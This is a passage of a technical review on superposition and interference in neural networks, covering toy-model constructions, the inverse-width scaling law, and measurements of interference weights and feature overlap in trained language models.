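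This bears on premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that interference per pair of tasks shrinks too slowly. Here each idle circuit adds $zd^2/D^2$ to the squared error of an active one, and at fixed depth that amount is inversely proportional to the parameter count. If the parameter count and the number of circuits both grow a hundredfold, each idle circuit adds a hundredth as much noise, so the total stays the same. The number of unrelated circuits can't grow much faster than the parameter count, because the network would have too few parameters to specify them.

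The pessimistic argument is stronger if $z$, the number of active circuits, grows with model size. Storage alone would let the number of active features, $k$, rise in proportion to width. But if $z$ rose that fast, the total number of circuits, $T$, could also rise only in proportion to width without adding noise. A hundredfold increase in parameters at fixed depth, which makes the network about ten times wider, would then make room for only ten times as many circuits. How $z$ changes with model size is as uncertain as how $k$ does, although a prompt that sets several tasks at once presumably raises $z$.

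Extra layers add parameters but don't let the network run more circuits in parallel, and a circuit that runs through every layer accumulates more noise as layers are added. A model that grows mainly in depth would therefore gain less than these figures suggest, unless its circuits are short or it removes noise along the way.

The large network in this construction also has no residual stream, so each layer replaces the previous one's activations. The result should carry over to networks with a residual stream, but the circuits would have to be arranged differently to keep the noise contained. A residual stream could help or hurt, because it would preserve both earlier results and their noise.

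### How nonlinearities remove noise

Without noise removal, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. In the example that factor is 4, so an error of 0.125 at layer 1 would become 0.5, 2 and 8 at the next three layers. When the ReLUs clear the noise from idle circuits, the errors at those layers are about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

A flat stretch in a nonlinear function makes this possible, because inputs that differ slightly produce the same output. Two ReLUs are enough to clean up an on/off signal:

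$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.5)$$

The function $g$ maps anything below 0.25 to 0 and anything above 0.75 to 1, so readings of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0 and 1. A reading of 0.4 becomes 0.3, so part of the error remains. The second ReLU matters because the simpler function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, doubles any shortfall below 1, and a 5% error grows to 80% in four layers. Both neurons in $g$ are active when the signal is on, so a network can suppress noise even where many of its neurons are active.

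This works for values that should be either 0 or 1. If a circuit passes on an angle or another quantity that can take any value, no function can distinguish a slightly wrong value from a correct one without further information. The network would first have to round such values to a limited set.

A neuron that an active circuit is using has to respond to its input, so it also passes on the noise in that input. The construction therefore gives each circuit only a small share of the network's neurons.

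Hänni and colleagues deal with the problem by alternating layers that compute ANDs with error-correction layers, each of which reduces the interference in a set of on/off features, provided it is small to begin with. A network of width $n$ can then imitate a logic circuit about $n^{1.5}$ wide on nearly all sparse inputs, but it needs twice the depth. A hundredfold increase in parameters at fixed depth would allow a circuit about 32 times as wide, compared with roughly 100 times as many outputs for Adler and Shavit.

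*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's higher capacity to thresholding after each stage, which restores exact values. Shi and colleagues are not convinced that exactness alone explains the gap, because the two results concern different tasks and allow different numbers of active features. The $n^{1.5}$ figure comes from one construction, and a better one may be possible.

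Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors too. Small changes to their activations often have very little effect on the output. If a model corrects each feature separately, many small errors spread over different features should do less damage than one error of the same total length along a single feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes this as a test and reports evidence for the pattern, which does not appear for random directions. This suggests that models do some correction, but it does not show how much noise they remove.

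### A hand-coded test

A follow-up experiment tested the repaired construction in a network whose weights were set by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, or about 2.2 circuit neurons for every network neuron. At each layer, an active circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle. Two of the circuit's neurons tracked whether it was active, using the function $g$. The network had no separate error-correction layers.

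The average active circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed sooner. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 worked for the first two rotations, and with two active, all worked for only the first. With three active, at least one circuit failed on its first rotation.

The formulas predicted small errors well, but in later layers the errors grew faster than predicted. Noise had become strong enough to turn on neurons that should have stayed off, and those neurons let in more noise, which turned on still more neurons. Interference can therefore get worse suddenly once it is too strong for the nonlinearity to suppress.

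The predictions held when $Td^2/D^2$ was below about 0.004. In the worked example above it is 0.0625, well above that cutoff. If the same cutoff applied there, the network could hold only about 260 circuits, whose neurons would barely outnumber its own, so there would be almost no sharing. At twice the width it could hold about 1,050 circuits, with two circuit neurons for each of its own. Sharing neurons would then help more in wider networks, contrary to the pessimistic argument. However, the cutoff comes from one kind of circuit, which is demanding because the rotated vectors can't be rounded. Circuits that need only one or two layers, such as simple factual lookups, might still work with more crowding.

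### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found a case where training succeeds. They trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network reached a squared error of about 0.06 per active feature, lower than the error of about 0.083 from computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest.

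In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues trace this advantage to an accident of the setup. The network had a residual connection, and its inputs lay along random, slightly overlapping directions. Together these mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. The task was in effect to produce

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the accidental mixing. The trained network gained its advantage by fitting part of $M$. When the researchers removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had first trained with it. Shi and colleagues caution that the curves come from single runs and that the full mechanism is still unexplained.

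In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and compared two losses. With squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that computes half of them perfectly. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but as much as 16 under the fourth power, which therefore penalizes ignoring a function much more than computing many functions slightly wrong.

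In the resulting network, each feature uses five to seven neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the other feature's output became the strongest every time. The outputs are only about 81% of their correct size, which makes the signal less accurate but limits interference by also shrinking the leakage into inactive features.

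Training can therefore produce sharing, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, not on either of these losses. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability assigned to the correct token approaches zero, which might favor sharing, but these experiments don't test that. They also use a single layer of neurons, so they can't measure propagation error, which begins at layer 2.

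Results from other small networks are mixed. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes inputs into a separate overlapping channel for each output, also emerges in small trained networks. *Computation in Superposition* compares a trained network with a handcrafted one that recognizes valid pairs of first and last names. The trained network only partly uses the handcrafted mechanism. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained to compute the ANDs of all pairs learned dense circuits and did not approach the theoretical limits, though the experiment restricted its neurons but not its parameters.

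Finding a computed feature in a language model would not show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes the AND of every pair of sparse features readable even with random weights, so a probe could find many such features that no later layer uses.

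## Small trained networks and the inverse-width law

When researchers train a small network on artificial data, they choose the features themselves, so they can measure how much of the loss comes from interference and how that changes with width. In the best-known result of this kind, the loss from interference is inversely proportional to width. If language models behave the same way, interference hurts their performance, but less as they get wider. In this section, $d$ is again the number of features, and $k$ is the average number active at once.

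### Accepting interference to store more features

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained takes a list $x$ of $d$ feature values, compresses it into $m$ numbers, and tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, which the network uses both to store and to read the feature. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the squared error in feature $i$.

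Without the ReLU, the best network with $m$ dimensions stores the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, networks did the same when most features were active most of the time. As the features became sparser, networks with 20 features and five dimensions began to store more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the more important ones followed.

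Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the error from ignoring a feature and the interference from storing it. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative overlaps without adding error. A negative constant $b$ can remove small positive overlaps too, but this adds error. For example, five equally important features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon if each is active 5% of the time. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. To remove the interference between neighbors completely, the network could use a constant of −0.45 and lengthen its vectors to a squared length of 1.45. A feature with value 1 would then read correctly as 1, but a value of 0.5 would read as only 0.28. The trained networks instead ended up with a slight negative constant and slightly longer vectors.

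A larger experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The number of stored features per dimension depended on sparsity but hardly on width, so doubling the width doubled the number of features the network stored. The number of stored features active at once then doubles too, which leaves $k/m$ unchanged, so in this setting a wider network's readouts are no noisier.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy model to real networks. They suspect the neat geometric shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

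### Missing features and overlapping features

Liu and colleagues used nearly the same network to find out how loss depends on width. Their version weights all errors equally, but some features are more common than others. In most experiments, feature $i$ is active with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that a few common features account for more of the activity. On average, one feature is active at a time, and active features take values between 0 and 2.

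Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under strong decay, a feature keeps its vector only if storing it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking, and the network ends up storing roughly $m$ features. They also reversed the technique, pushing every feature's vector toward length 1, so that the network stored all the features. This let them change the amount of superposition without changing the data.

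With little superposition, nearly all the loss came from features that the network had left out. Each missing feature adds $\tfrac43 p_i$ to the loss, since $\tfrac43$ is the mean square of a value between 0 and 2. If the network stores the $m$ most common features perfectly, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac43\sum_{i>m}p_i\;\propto\; m^{-(\alpha-1)}\qquad(\alpha>1)$$

The exponent depends on the data, and if the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

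With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 10,240 features at widths from 8 to 1,024. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.01 when feature frequencies declined exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they declined linearly. The loss was therefore close to inversely proportional to width for all three distributions. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss, so interference increased the loss less than leaving features out did.

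The inverse-width law follows from the geometry of overlaps. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, with value 1. The readout of feature $i$ then includes the overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$, and the square of this overlap adds to the loss. For random unit vectors, the mean squared overlap is $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. If the number of features stays fixed, doubling the width halves the total squared overlap. The ReLU and the constant remove part of this error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they don't change the exponent.

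The law breaks down when feature frequencies are very uneven, because only about $m^2/2$ directions can all have overlaps close to the minimum. In the trained networks, roughly that many features, the most common ones, had long vectors and small overlaps. The network squeezed the rest together with larger overlaps. If those remaining features dominate the loss, it is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. The measured exponents roughly fit the rule

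$$\text{exponent}\;\approx\;\max\{1,\;2(\alpha-1)\}$$

The following table gives the fall in loss that these formulas predict when the width doubles.

| Frequency exponent $\alpha$ | Network stores only the top $m$ features | Network stores all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 75% |

The rule is empirical, and its use of the larger exponent is odd. When two power laws are added, the one that decays more slowly dominates at large widths, so the combined exponent should be the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training favors common features more as $\alpha$ rises, but they can't predict where the change happens. When they made the networks wide enough for all 1,000 features to have small overlaps, the exponent at high $\alpha$ still rose above 1 but stayed below $2(\alpha-1)$. This uncertainty matters little for a comparison with language,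 where token frequencies have an $\alpha$ of about 1.

### What happens if more features are active

In these width experiments, the network gets wider while the number of features and the number active at once stay fixed, but the pessimistic argument assumes that both grow with model size. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) examines how the loss depends on width, the number of features and the number active at once. Its main example has 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 are active on average, and the network does not have to store them all.

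Below a critical width, the network stored more features than it had dimensions but ignored the others, and its loss barely fell as it got wider. Above the critical width it stored every feature, and the loss fell roughly as $1/m$. The critical width is about $k\ln(d/k)$ times a constant of order 1. Well above it, the sum of squared errors is approximately

$$L\;\approx\;\frac{2\sigma^2k^2}{m}\,\ln\frac dk$$

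where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an active feature's value, which is $\tfrac13$ here. The total signal that the network has to reconstruct is $\tfrac43k$, so the fraction it loses is

$$\frac{k}{2m}\,\ln\frac dk$$

This is the ratio $k/m$ from the analysis of random directions, with a logarithm for the total number of features. If $k$ doubles along with the width, the absolute loss and the signal both roughly double, so the network reconstructs about the same fraction of the signal. If only $d$ grows, the loss hardly changes. The inverse-width law therefore supports the expectation that interference will hurt less as models grow only if $k$ rises more slowly than $m$, and whether it does is still unknown for language models.

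The estimate of the critical width has the same weakness. If 50 of a million features are active, $k\ln(d/k)$ is about 500, far below the width of a large language model. If 1,000 are active, it is about 6,900. Liu and colleagues found that loss rises in proportion to $k$, not $k^2$, but they tested only values of $k$ from 1 to about 7.5. The formula of Guo and colleagues holds when many features are active.

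If $k$ grew faster than the width, the network would eventually fall below the critical width and stop storing some features, so the damage would appear as missing abilities rather than ever-noisier readouts. A toy model of this kind also can't fully reproduce the pessimistic claim, because with the best possible weights, a wider network can leave its extra dimensions unused and so never does worse than a narrower one on the same data. Interference can cancel the benefit of extra width, but performance would decline only if training missed the better solution or the data changed.

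### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of openly available models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the output matrix, which has one row per token. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of the final stream vector with that token's row. After "The capital of France is", the final stream vector should align with the row for "Paris" and as few others as possible. If other rows overlap with the "Paris" row, wrong tokens get some of the probability.

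The output matrices have far more rows than dimensions, and every row has a clearly nonzero length, so the matrices are in strong superposition by the toy model's standard. After scaling all rows to length 1, Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

Language models use cross-entropy rather than squared error, but a similar argument applies if the final stream vector points exactly along the correct token's row. In an expansion of the cross-entropy for small overlaps, the terms proportional to the overlaps mostly cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative, and the remainder depends on the data rather than on width. The main term that depends on width is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps, which gives $1/m$ again. This assumes that the rows don't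 change much in length as models grow, and their average length did stay roughly constant.

The next step was to measure each model's loss on four collections of text and fit

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{\beta}}+L_0$$

with the same $C$ and $\beta$ for all models but a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent $\beta$ was $0.91\pm0.04$. For the Chinchilla models, loss falls as the 0.35 power of the parameter count. Combining this with the 2.52 power that relates parameter count to width, Liu and colleagues infer an exponent of $0.88\pm0.06$.

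If the interpretation is right, interference raises the loss of language models, but by less as they get wider. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by 47%. Doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters, so the returns diminish but remain positive.

Total loss fell whether or not the interpretation is right. That total includes any loss from interference, so interference did not outweigh the benefits of growth in these models. Loss from interference could still have increased if loss from other sources fell by more.

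### Other explanations of the exponent

The overlap measurement does not show that training arranged the rows to limit interference, because an output matrix filled with random numbers would also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. Some of the overlap is also useful. Liu and colleagues point out that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so placing their rows close together can help a model predict the next word. The average over all pairs therefore mixes interference with useful similarity.

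Tokens are also a questionable stand-in for features. The vocabulary has a fixed size within each model family, but the pessimistic argument is about the additional things a larger model learns. A feature such as "this text is sarcastic" has no row of its own in the output matrix. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where most of a transformer's computation happens. They conclude that the results support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

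An exponent near 1 can have other causes. If feature frequencies had an $\alpha$ of 1.9 and a model simply left out the rarest features, the formula for missing features would give an exponent of 0.9. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation because token frequencies are much less uneven than that. But nobody knows the frequencies of the features or skills that language models learn, and they need not match those of tokens.

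Another explanation is averaging. If several parts of a network estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Song and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive a loss inversely proportional to width. Bahri and colleagues (2024) reach the same exponent for networks that grow while their training data stays fixed. In both cases a wider network is better because it has more copies to average, not because its features overlap less. Liu and colleagues reply that these theories apply to models with spare capacity, while language models have far more features than dimensions. This is plausible, but it assumes the claim about features that the comparison was supposed to test.

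The 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues suggests checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change. The toy networks pass a version of this test, because the loss changed when Liu and colleagues changed superposition directly. They did not run the equivalent experiment on a language model. They also don't know why language models would be in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that produced it in the toy networks, although they suspect cross-entropy encourages it.

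### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so a plot of loss against width also includes the effect of depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two with the formula

$$L=L_0+\frac{a_1}{m}+\frac{a_2}{\ell}+\frac{a_3}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ measures training time, and the coefficients $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ depend on the data and the architecture. They attribute the width term to superposition. The depth term comes from averaging, on the theory that many layers do similar work and their errors partly cancel.

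Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted the coefficients. The formula agreed with the losses of the Pythia and Chinchilla models, but they say that the Pythia results for width and depth are less conclusive than those for training time. They estimated three numbers from only the six largest Pythia models. In Farseer, a third model family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so it is impossible to fit the width and depth terms separately.

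We can use the formula to estimate how much interference might contribute to the loss. A model has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so a 1% increase in width uses as many parameters as a 2% increase in depth. At the best shape for a given parameter count, these two changes must lower the loss equally, so the width term must be twice the depth term. Overlaps would then cause two thirds of the loss that depends on model size. This split follows from the assumed exponents, so it is not independent evidence that overlaps matter.

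The formula is hard to test well with existing models, because the loss changes little near the best shape. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore put the best ratio of width to depth at about 64, but ratios from about 20 to 180 would raise the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 small language models of different shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. At a fixed parameter count, a wider model has fewer layers, and the widest models were not the best. The best depth rose as about the 0.46 power of the parameter count and the best width as about the 0.27 power, whereas the formula of Liu and Gore implies one third for both. If the loss were the sum of one power law in width and another in depth, these results would require the width exponent to be about 1.7 times the depth exponent. Sun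 and colleagues caution that their fit does not separate loss due to representation from loss due to processing, and models this small may not follow the formula yet.

They also measured what they call gradient superposition, which combines how strongly a model's outputs respond to small input changes with how much those responses overlap. At each of the five budgets from 10 to 50 million parameters, shapes with lower gradient superposition had lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative.

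This is some evidence that overlap contributes to loss, but the measure covers the whole network and includes the strength of its responses, so it is not a measure of cross-talk in the residual stream. A low value also doesn't imply that a model has learned its features well. In a toy experiment by the same researchers, a predictor that always gave the average answer had a value of zero, and its loss was slightly lower than that of the network trained on the most data.

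### Interference can speed up training

The inverse-width law describes networks at the end of training, but shared dimensions also affect how quickly a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to multiply each of 1,024 features by its own fixed number. One network had a dimension for every feature. The others passed the features through a narrower layer, where fixed random directions made them overlap.

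The network without overlaps learned common features first and rare ones much later, so its learning speed depended on the data distribution. With frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.1}$ and all features equally important, its loss fell as training time to the power −0.09. When features overlapped, the exponent was close to −1 for every distribution tested. Training ten times as long would cut the loss by about 19% in the first case and 90% in the second, if the power law held. Chen and colleagues explain that random directions mix common features with rare ones, so an update that helps a common feature also changes the weights that rare features use, and the network learns all of them in parallel.

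The advantage was temporary. The narrower networks' loss eventually plateaued because they couldn't reconstruct everything, while the full-width network's loss could keep falling toward zero. Across widths from 32 to 512, the plateau loss scaled as width to the power −1.30, a somewhat faster decline than the inverse-width law gives.

Overlap between features can therefore speed up learning in one phase and limit the final result. But the task only required the network to rescale each feature, so the benefit may not extend to tasks that need different computations. Chen and colleagues did not derive the exponent of −1, and language models don't appear to share it. When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent relating loss to training time in four Pythia models, they got values between −0.31 and −0.37. They attribute this slower fall in loss to the softmax function, which turns a language model's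 scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues' networks do not have this function.

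## Interference measured inside trained language models

Researchers don't choose a language model's features, so to measure interference they first have to find unrelated features or connections. Then they have to show that the overlap between them raises the loss or lowers accuracy. Few studies do both, and the one that comes closest uses a model with only 2.9 million parameters. Studies of larger models mostly measure shifts in the output or correlations with errors.

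### Which connections count as interference

Olah and colleagues describe a toy network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions and has 9,900 connections it doesn't need. They consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a connection's actual and ideal strength, so even a useful connection can contain some. Under the second, a whole connection counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

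The useful connections were clearly positive in both the original network and a second copy trained from a different random starting point. The strength of a useless connection in one copy did not predict its strength in the other, as we would expect if the useless connections were noise.

In this network, the useful connections were the strongest, which made them easy to find. But in a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and useless connections overlapped in strength, so no cutoff could separate them.

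Another variant had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The connections between the sets varied much more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. We would expect this if training tolerates strong overlaps wherever they do no damage. It also means the average overlap in a trained network can exaggerate the actual interference. Olah and colleagues call all these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

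### A one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss-based definition to a real transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer model with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model lacks the usual step that rescales the residual stream, so every direct path from one component to another is a fixed product of matrices.

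The individual neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the MLP's output using 4,096 more interpretable features. They multiplied out the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and the scores for each possible next token. This gave about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters. These connections can't vary independently, because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions.

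For example, the strength of the connection from the token "IN" to the score for "utions" is the dot product of two vectors of 256 numbers, each of which also determines thousands of other connections. It is the strongest positive connection of its kind from "IN", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model reaches the "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the connection pushes it toward "utions" instead of the correct continuation, "E".

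The model still predicts the correct token, "E", even though each of its three main paths scores a wrong token highest: " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP. Each path also gives "E" a fairly high score, while their scores for other tokens differ, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each connection two ratings. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a connection of strength $w$ to the score of token $j$, it is

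$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the source (1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise), $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. A strong connection has little effect if its target is very unlikely. For example, with $w=2$ and an active source, the expression is 0.5 when $p_j$ is one half, but 0.00002 when $p_j$ is one in 100,000.

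Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the researchers remove the connection, so a positive value means that the connection was useful. On a single token, the change is

$$\Delta L=\ln\!\left(1-p_j\,(1-e^{-sw})\right)+\begin{cases}sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the connection from "IN" to "utions", the second term is always zero, because "utions" is never correct there. The first term is negative whenever the connection is active, because $w$ is positive. Removing the connection therefore lowers the loss every time "IN" occurs, but by at most about $p_j$, which is very small because the other paths keep "utions" improbable. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", which lead to plausible continuations such as "T" and "E".

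Helpfulness may understate the harm from interference. It is measured for each connection with the rest of the model in place, including whatever pushes "utions" back down. If the model uses some of its capacity to do that, interference does more harm than this measurement shows.

### How much harm the useless connections do

Turner and colleagues removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss, in nats, on new text. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

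| Share of connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the connections therefore hardly matter. With only 1% left, about as many as the model has parameters, performance was much worse.

To find out which connections do harm, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 connections, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective ones had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, some connections were helpful and others harmful. The most effective connections were all helpful, and in each of the six types of connection, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Turner and colleagues find this intuitive, since training would be expected to correct harmful connections with large effects more than those whose effects barely reach the output.

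A separate random sample of 7,765 connections gives a rough estimate of the total harm. About 48% of them were helpful on average and roughly 40% were harmful, but the harmful ones were much weaker, and their combined harm was about 8% of the helpful ones' combined benefit. Scaled up to all 331 million connections, the harm is about 0.5 nats and the benefit about 6.1. The difference, 5.7, is fairly close to the 4.9 nats by which the model beats random guessing, so the estimate is probably not badly wrong.

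Half a nat would be a substantial part of the model's total loss of 3.4. But the effects of separate connections don't simply add up. For one feature that detects line breaks, large inputs from token positions arrive by two different paths and nearly cancel, so removing one has a very different effect from removing both. A random sample also contains few of the rare connections that matter most. And avoiding superposition wouldn't lower the loss by the full half nat, because with only 256 dimensions the model would lose many of the helpful connections too.

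This measurement comes from one model of one size, so it can't establish a trend. If the pessimistic claim is right, harm as a share of benefit would rise from 8% as models grew, but nobody has repeated the measurement at other sizes. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, and the model has only one layer, so it can't be used to study how noise builds up from layer to layer.

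Anthropic's researchers had earlier studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, and found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected these connections were interference weights but did not measure their effect on the loss.

### Unrelated features in models of up to 70 billion parameters

*Signal in the Noise* studies overlap between features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Gong, Lai and colleagues found the features with sparse autoencoders and measured the interference between two features as the cosine between their directions. To make sure the features were unrelated, they compared short descriptions of what each one responds to. They then added one feature's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the output moved toward the other feature's tokens.

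It did, and more so for pairs with larger overlaps. For example, strengthening a feature for certain surnames in Pythia-70M made "Berlin" and "London" more likely after "In the next week, we will go to".

They also tested larger models, using tokens that activate interfering features in the two small models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they derived vectors from these tokens and added them to the activations. After they tuned the strength, this moved target tokens into the ten most likely next tokens more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions. They also put the tokens in front of unfinished sentences, the only method they used on Llama-3.1-70B. A prompt succeeded if a token of the target type, such as a place name, entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate for locations was 28.2%, compared with 24.5% for random tokens, and for science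 terms it was 48.2%, compared with 42.2%. The difference was statistically significant for all eight target types except colors and times.

The same test on Llama-3.1-8B allows a limited comparison of sizes. Averaged over the eight types, the high-interference tokens beat random ones by 1.2 percentage points in the 8B model and 2.4 in the 70B model. This difference doesn't clearly support the pessimistic claim, because the figures vary a lot between types and the success rate for random tokens also changed between the models, falling from 31% to 7% for numbers. The test also measures how well tricks found in two small models transfer, so it could miss plenty of interference specific to the model being tested.

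The transfer is surprising because useless connections in the toy networks differed from one training run to the next. One explanation is that some of these overlaps reflect real patterns in text. Two language models evaluated about 459,000 of the shared pairs, and at least one labeled the link plausible in 28% of them. For example, a feature for playing cards overlapped with one for people who write economic studies, apparently because Card is also an economist's surname. In a separate test, a language model compared a high-interference pair with a low-interference pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and it chose the high-interference pair as more closely related 64% of the time. Some of the measured interference may therefore help prediction.

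In the study's one small test of accuracy, the researchers added 174 interference vectors, one at a time and at reduced strength, to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Accuracy started at 77.2% and fell by an average of 2.77%, although 25 of the vectors raised it. The researchers added this interference on purpose, and interference from ordinary text may do much less harm.

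### Predicting errors from angles

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model makes without any intervention. They asked whether the overlap between two concepts predicts that the model will fail to combine them.

One task was to answer two-step questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers recorded the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B for each step separately and calculated the angle between the two vectors to measure their overlap. They used only questions where the model could answer each step on its own. When they grouped the questions by overlap, groups with more overlap had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86. For individual questions, the correlation was only −0.21, so overlap accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether the model is right.

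The sign of the correlation also depends on a correction. Prompts of the same general kind have similar stream vectors, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted the average vector of each kind. Without this step the correlation was +0.18, which would mean that more overlap is associated with success. The correction is reasonable, but this dependence means the result needs to be replicated.

In a second task, the model had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. It again tended to make more errors when a fact and a language overlapped more, but the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

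Lu and colleagues compared sizes only in small transformers that they trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. These are the results for networks that saw 4% of the possible commands during training:

| Width | Accuracy on new commands | Correlation between overlap and success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | −0.07 |
| 12 | 70% | −0.28 |
| 32 | 79% | −0.18 |
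| 64 | 79% | −0.22 |

Accuracy rose with width and then leveled off, and the correlation shows no clear trend. Training data made a larger difference. At width 64, accuracy rose from 79% to 99.9% when the share of commands in training rose from 4% to 80%, and concepts became more nearly perpendicular. SCAN's commands use only about a dozen words, so a network of width 64 has room to make them all perpendicular. The overlap in the networks with less training data therefore came from incomplete learning, not a lack of dimensions. Incomplete learning could also explain some errors in Llama, since concepts that are rare in the training data may be both poorly separated and difficult for other reasons.

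### Disturbances that don't reach the output

Overlap does no damage if later layers remove its effects. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran two unrelated prompts, A and B, and recorded the residual stream vector at the last token after the first layer. Then they reran prompt A, replacing its vector with a mixture of the two that moved from A's to B's in 50 equal steps, and measured how far the final layer's output shifted.

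In untrained models, the output changed roughly in proportion to the disturbance. In trained models, it usually barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

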